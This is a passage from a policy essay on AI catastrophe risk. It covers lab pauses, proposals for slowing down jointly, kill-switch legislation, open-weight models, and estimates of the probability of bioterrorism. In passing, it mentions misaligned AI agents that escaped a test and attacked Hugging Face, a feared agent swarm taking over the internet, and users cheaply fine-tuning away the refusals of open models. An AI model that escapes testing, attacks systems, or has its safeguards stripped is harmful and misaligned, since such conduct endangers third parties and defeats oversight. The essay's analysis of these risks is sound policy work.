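Both pauses were short and followed incidents that could have harmed OpenAI. They are good evidence that a company will stop briefly to fix its own problems, but they give little reason to think it would stop for months to protect everyone else. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that the September pause had hurt it competitively and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Developer A in the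 table faces the same problem.

### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out a plan for a joint slowdown. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He supports one now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

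His first step is for companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He warns that parts of the second step are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on.

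Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China. This resembles the two-developer example, with countries in place of companies.

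His administration has also worked against rules within the United States. In February it told Utah's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

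On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research more capable ones, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

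Outsiders cannot check the delay because only Anthropic knew the original date, a criticism made in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The newsletter adds that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule. It still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay to investors, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, but a competitor that can't verify it has little reason to slow down in return. The embedded evaluators, who have begun work at Anthropic, could help with this if competitors trust them.

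Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the table, careful companies gain staff and customers, which makes up for some of the lost market. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His evidence for the benefit is mostly his own recruiting experience, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

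### A rule for every developer

Amodei now wants a law, because one company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger everyone. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could also block the training of models above a certain level of ability if safety had not kept up. But he proposes no figures for that level, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

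OpenAI has suggested a measure called perplexity that could help to set such limits. It tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The company has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

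Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that a collective rule needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. By the end of 2026 the leading American companies were close to agreeing on the definition and had started work on monitoring. They had not agreed where to draw the line, and only governments could punish violations.

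The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied. The FRONTIER Act, another bill on the most capable models, has run into a dispute over whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws.

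Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what the party will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump.

### When an open model catches up

Even if every American company obeyed such a law, a developer elsewhere could publish an open-weight model with the same abilities. Anthropic's filters and bans would then do little to stop an attacker, who could download that model instead.

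Open models may also refuse harmful requests, but users can train them to stop refusing. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that this costs a few thousand dollars at most. People often share the altered models, and he says anyone can find 15,000 of them on Hugging Face. That figure is a poor measure of the danger because it includes weak models as well as capable ones.

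How long a safeguard remains useful therefore depends on how far open models lag behind. Casper estimates the lag at about six months, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, at four months, and Britain's AISI at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If AISI's range holds, an open model will match the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. The lag on any particular skill could be shorter or longer.

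A single open developer can't prevent this by holding back. If ten developers could publish such a model, and each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release would be 89%.

Publishing models also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model's parameters, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking a company for permission. A hospital can use one to look for weaknesses in its network without sending the details to an AI company. Restrictions on closed models can also hinder defenders, since the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses their advanced cyber requests too. And open models limit the power of the companies that own the best closed ones.

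The main reply to the case for open models is that nobody can recall one after its release. If Anthropic discovers that one of its own models is more dangerous than it thought, it can switch the model off for everyone, but copies of an open model stay in circulation. The argument that open models spread power is also weaker than it looks. Running the largest models at scale takes many expensive chips, so open models spread power more to other companies and governments than to ordinary people.

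A rule that lets developers publish models below a threshold of dangerous ability, but not those above it, could mostly reconcile these arguments. Most of the benefits to research and defence don't require the most dangerous models. But the rule would have to bind developers in every country that can build such models, and a company that is behind its competitors has a commercial reason to publish, because free models attract users.

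Developers can also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, as Evo's developers did and as Casper recommends for closed models. A user who removes such a model's refusals still can't get material from it that it never learned, although someone with the right data could teach it. Filtering is less promising for cyber attack, because hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

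### Finding flaws and repairing them

The spread of hacking skill would matter less if it helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders have one large advantage, because once they repair a flaw everywhere, no attacker can exploit it. But a fix can take a long time to reach everyone.

OpenAI's agents came across a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use, while testing the company's defences. The Straits Times reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. AI found a danger that people had missed for months, but users were exposed because the fix had not reached them.

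AI can therefore help attackers more than defenders even when both sides have the same model. Suppose attackers take 20 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and users take 30 days to install the fix. Users are then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and users install fixes no faster, the exposure grows to 29 days.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI finds flaws for defenders, including the Brotli case and the results of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But those results are a count of flaws, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many attacks the repairs prevented. Casper expects a period of disruption that may not last forever. The disruption seems likely to be temporary for browsers and other software that companies update constantly, but old equipment in a power station may stay exposed for much longer.

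Companies that rely on the same software could jointly pay for its upkeep and faster repairs. But much of this software is free, so each company can leave the cost to the others.

### Why germs are harder to defend against

An attacker with a working pathogen probably has a bigger advantage over defenders than a hacker does. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of it. An outbreak can spread widely during such a delay, since one that doubles every week grows sixteenfold in four weeks.

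Making a pathogen is much harder than writing malicious software, and most attackers would fail at that stage. Biology favours the attacker only once the pathogen has been made. If AI makes pathogens easier to produce without speeding up the testing and manufacture of medical countermeasures, the balance will shift towards the attacker.

The most useful defences may be those that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and monitoring sewage for new germs. Governments could put these in place before an attack, but they tend to spend too little on them because the benefit is invisible if nothing happens, and because a country that stops an outbreak early also protects neighbours that paid nothing.

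### Spies, submarines and hotlines

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend asking whether a new technology makes defensive actions harder to tell from offensive ones. Hacking already does this, since a victim often can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage. A government that breaks into an enemy's network only to get warning of an attack therefore makes the enemy feel less safe, a problem scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. AI could make the dilemma worse by shortening the time between entry and damage, leaving a government that discovers an intruder with hours to respond instead of weeks.

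The same fear is more dangerous when it concerns nuclear weapons that an enemy might destroy in a first strike. Suppose a country hides 20 mobile missile launchers, and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The enemy then has a 12% chance of finding all 20. If AI raises the chance for each launcher to 99%, the chance of finding all 20 rises to 82%.

That still leaves an 18% chance that at least one launcher survives to destroy a city. Few leaders would accept those odds, which is a good reason to think deterrence will hold. The greater danger may come from the country with the launchers, which doesn't know how much its enemy can see. It could be tempted to fire first in a crisis. In calmer times, it could build more launchers or decoys, and its enemy might respond by building more weapons.

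In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement reduces the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it doesn't limit the use of AI to find missiles. Such a limit would be very hard to verify, because software that picks out lorries in satellite pictures for civilian purposes can also help look for missile launchers.

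The new hotline between Washington and Beijing is more modest, but it could help with accidents that look like attacks. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China's government might reasonably conclude that the United States had ordered the break-in. A phone call would help only if American officials knew what had happened, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

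## Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is

Competition may make a catastrophe more likely, but how much that matters depends on how likely one already was. Researchers who have tried to estimate this mostly put the chance of a deliberate or accidental man-made epidemic at well under 1% a year today, and at around 1% if AI improves in certain ways. A larger panel of experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons or cyber attacks would cause a catastrophe at 21% over five years. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a catastrophe.

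A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is not a probability of disaster. If a model answers 60% of virology questions correctly, that doesn't give anyone a 60% chance of starting an epidemic. To get from ability to risk, one also needs to know how many people would try and how much harm they would do:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm if an attempt succeeds

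Suppose someone tries to start an epidemic once every ten years, with a 1% chance of success, and that success would kill a million people. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. A model that doubled the chance of success would add another 1,000 deaths a year. If someone tried only once in a thousand years, the same model would add 10 deaths a year. Tests of the model provide information about the chance of success, but almost none about how often people would try or how many would die.

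The expected 1,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. In nearly every year nobody would die, and very occasionally a million people would.

### A worked example: the lone attacker

Righetti (2025), a researcher at GovAI, applies this reasoning in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* to attacks by one to five people who act without a state or terrorist organisation and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He divides potential attackers into three groups by education, because the groups differ so much in size and skill.

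He then asks what would change if AI passed two tests. AI would pass the first if a trial found that it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory within three months. It would pass the second if it helped such graduates write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. The arrows in the table show his estimates before and after AI passes both tests. The last row gives the product of his central values.

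| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
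| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

Without the new AI, the three groups together would carry out about 8 attacks in 1,000 years, with PhDs responsible for three-quarters of them. With it, they would carry out about 57, with graduates responsible for most. Righetti thinks that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, because an attacker may choose a virus that doesn't spread well among people. His 100,000 simulations with varying inputs gave an annual chance of such an epidemic of 0.15% without the new AI and 1.05% with it.

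He assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. In his simulations, the median expected deaths are 2,000 a year without the new AI and 14,000 with it. Multiplying the central values gives about twice as many. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, he estimates 52,000.

Righetti's estimate depends most on two inputs, the number of people who would attempt an attack and the number of deaths. His 90% range for PhDs who would try is 0.03 to 3 per million, and his range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. Both ranges span a factor of 100, while his range for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic spans a factor of four.

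Motive is also the hardest input to measure. Righetti looked through past terrorist cases for people who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could have, and found about two in 30 years. He also compared the motive with rarer kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, which have occurred at a rate of about 0.08 per million people per year. Secret cases could make the true number much higher. Public records show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the rate in public records.

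The effects of skill and motive also multiply. Raising the share of graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their motive to one per million, with no change in skill, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. Righetti thinks AI could do both, because more people might try something that had become easier. The doubled motive in the table is his guess at this effect. Without that doubling, the estimated annual chance of an epidemic with AI falls from 1.1% to about 0.7%.

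Righetti's estimates give some support to the objection, which Amodei takes seriously, that most would-be attackers lack patience. Righetti assumes that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. At present, most of the graduates who succeed would need to persist for at least a year. If AI reduced a year's work to three months, about four times as many people would be patient enough to finish it.

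Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates. Six were specialists and five were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Their median estimates were 0.1% without the new AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's. However, they had read his reasoning and numbers first, which probably pulled their answers towards his.

The higher figure is a forecast for a kind of AI that nobody has yet shown to exist. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI did not increase the share of beginners who completed the main tasks, let alone by ten percentage points. But Righetti's figure leaves out states and larger groups. Anthropic's August estimate for novel weapons, at most about 0.2% a year, covers well-resourced attackers, so it should be added to his figure.

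### Asking forecasters

A simpler method is to ask informed people for the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

The median expert put this chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, though most of those surveyed hadn't expected it until after 2030.

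The experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. They put the annual risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. In their view, ordinary safeguards could remove most of the added risk. But one measure they considered was keeping frontier models closed, which no single company or country can guarantee.

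A later survey suggests that the risk is still below 1.5% a year, even though AI has met the condition for that estimate. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about the risk in 2028, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median answer was still 0.3%, although this survey counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The two panels differed, so the comparison is rough. The experts in the first study had probably imagined that an AI that good at the test would also be very useful in a laboratory, and the two abilities turned out to be less closely linked than they thought.

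Parry and colleagues then told their panel the results of Active Site's trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, a modest change given that the result surprised most of them. They seem to have thought that a beginner's laboratory skill was only a small part of the risk. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they raised the estimate to 0.7%.

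These forecasters were too slow to expect AI to pass written tests and too quick to expect it to help in a laboratory. The virologists did worst at predicting the trial, despite their knowledge of viruses. Their median forecast was that 40% of beginners with AI would complete the main tasks, while the superforecasters predicted 16% and the actual figure was 5%.

Before the results came out, a quarter of the panel put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The agreement between the medians in different studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used answers from the institute's 2025 survey to build his model and recruited his superforecasters from the survey's participants.

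### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. They put the chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks at 21%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with those precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

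| Study | What counts | Period | Main estimate | Under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | An epidemic caused by a lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.15% | 1.05% with more capable AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | A human-caused outbreak, over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 0.7% if AI helps beginners fivefold |
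| Saeri and colleagues | Weapons and cyber attacks, over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Five years | 21% | 12% with precautions |

The longer period explains only some of the gap. An annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and an annual risk of 1.5% comes to only about 7%. The definition of a catastrophe probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues defined one as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy.

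These thresholds are far apart. Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each did more than $100 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost well over a hundred times that amount. Righetti uses a US government figure of $8.75 million per life, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 11,400 deaths and a million deaths equivalent to nearly $9 trillion. An expert could therefore give a high probability of "catastrophe" while thinking mainly of cyber attacks that cost ten times as much as NotPetya and kill hardly anyone. Such attacks are a reasonable worry, but the 21% is not an estimate of the chance that AI helps to kill a million people.

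The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the other studies give medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the mean is about 7% and the median is 1%. The Delphi experts also had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, and people given such a task tend to assign some probability to every level. This may help explain why they put no risk below 5%.

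Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not measured frequencies. They note that forecasters in tournaments have put the chance at only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 under much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. They also warn against adding the risks together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the risks are not independent, and some overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

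MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established systems of risk management. That is surely right for a million deaths, but less obvious for a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy. The study is more useful for comparing risks, since the experts rated them all on the same scale. Weapons and cyber attacks came near the top.

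### How a first attack might happen

Governments can't tell from a probability alone what they need to prevent. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on October 15, 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has happened and work out what could have led to it. Stephen Casper and his co-authors describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about the first real one.

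Making specific predictions about how the first attack will happen is a good discipline in a field where almost any event can seem to confirm a vague warning. But these predictions are hard to check before an attack happens, and they don't measure how likely one is.

Casper has found in other work that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones and that their refusals are easy to remove. A terrorist who can use one has little reason to try to get past the classifiers on a closed model, unless the task needs abilities that no open model has yet. A closed model with poor safeguards would serve nearly as well. The first attack may therefore involve a model that has been dangerous for some time, even if its original developer or a competitor has since learned how to guard it.

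CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects terrorists to rely on publicly available commercial and open models, with propaganda and recruitment among their most important uses of AI. It expects the overall effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An attack with guns or explosives would be far easier than one with a virus. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give such conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. If AI helped somebody plan a bombing that killed 50 people, that would be a serious failure, but none of the estimates of epidemics would include it.

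In the same month as the pre-mortem, the director general of MI5 warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. His warning deserves some weight because MI5 may know of plots that never became public, and the absence of such cases is one of the main weaknesses in estimates of motive. But the warning is consistent with a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten, and outsiders can't examine any secret evidence behind it.

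### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point to the historical record. Righetti reports that biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. Nobody has confirmed a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible, although hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots.

The four years without such an attack since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are evidence against the most alarming estimates, but they hardly help anyone choose between the estimates that researchers actually give for a man-made epidemic. If the chance of an attack had been 20% a year, the chance of four years without one would have been 41%. At 1% a year it would have been 96%, and at 0.1% a year, 99.6%.

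The longer record is better evidence, though it mostly comes from a time when biological attacks were very hard. Some terrorists avoided them for that reason. Others had reasons that AI doesn't affect, such as not wanting to infect their own side, so attempts could remain rare even if the attacks became much easier.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) instead criticizes researchers' methods, arguing that they should study the whole chain leading to an attack, including materials, skills and laboratories, rather than concentrate on what a model knows. The criticism was fair at the time, and the first large laboratory trial partly supported it, because models that did extremely well on exams gave beginners little help with laboratory work. Righetti's method partly addresses this criticism by estimating the practical obstacles separately.

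"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader argument. They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They distrust numerical estimates of AI catastrophe, and they would place most defences against misuse outside the model. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Kapoor also signed the letter about DNA screening, which is another defence outside the model.

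Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, which would require millions of employers to reorganise their work. It is a weaker reason to doubt predictions of terrorism, because an attack requires only one small group to adopt the technology. Criminals have also adopted AI agents quickly, as Anthropic's cases show. The argument for defences outside the model is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the risk being small.

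The main reply to the sceptics is that a rare event can still account for most of the expected harm. Ten ordinary biological attacks a year, each killing 100 people, would cause 1,000 deaths a year. Righetti calculates that an extra 0.5% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 would cause an average of 1,500 a year. Decades without such an epidemic would be consistent with that probability.

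Anyone could use this reply to make a remote danger look important by imagining enough deaths. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic deliberately, so Righetti bases his death toll mainly on natural ones. Most of the estimates he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but without the rare cases that kill more than 100 million, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from extremely large epidemics, whose probability is very hard to check. Righetti says that the risk calls for action "but not overreaction", and that governments must weigh it against other dangers to public health, including natural pandemics.

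Some decisions don't need a precise estimate of the risk. The institute's experts thought that if half of all non-experts could make a virus, safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, that would save an average of at least 850 lives a year, worth about $7 billion at Righetti's price per life. A sceptic who gave that scenario only a one-in-ten chance would still have reason to spend up to $700 million a year on the safeguards.
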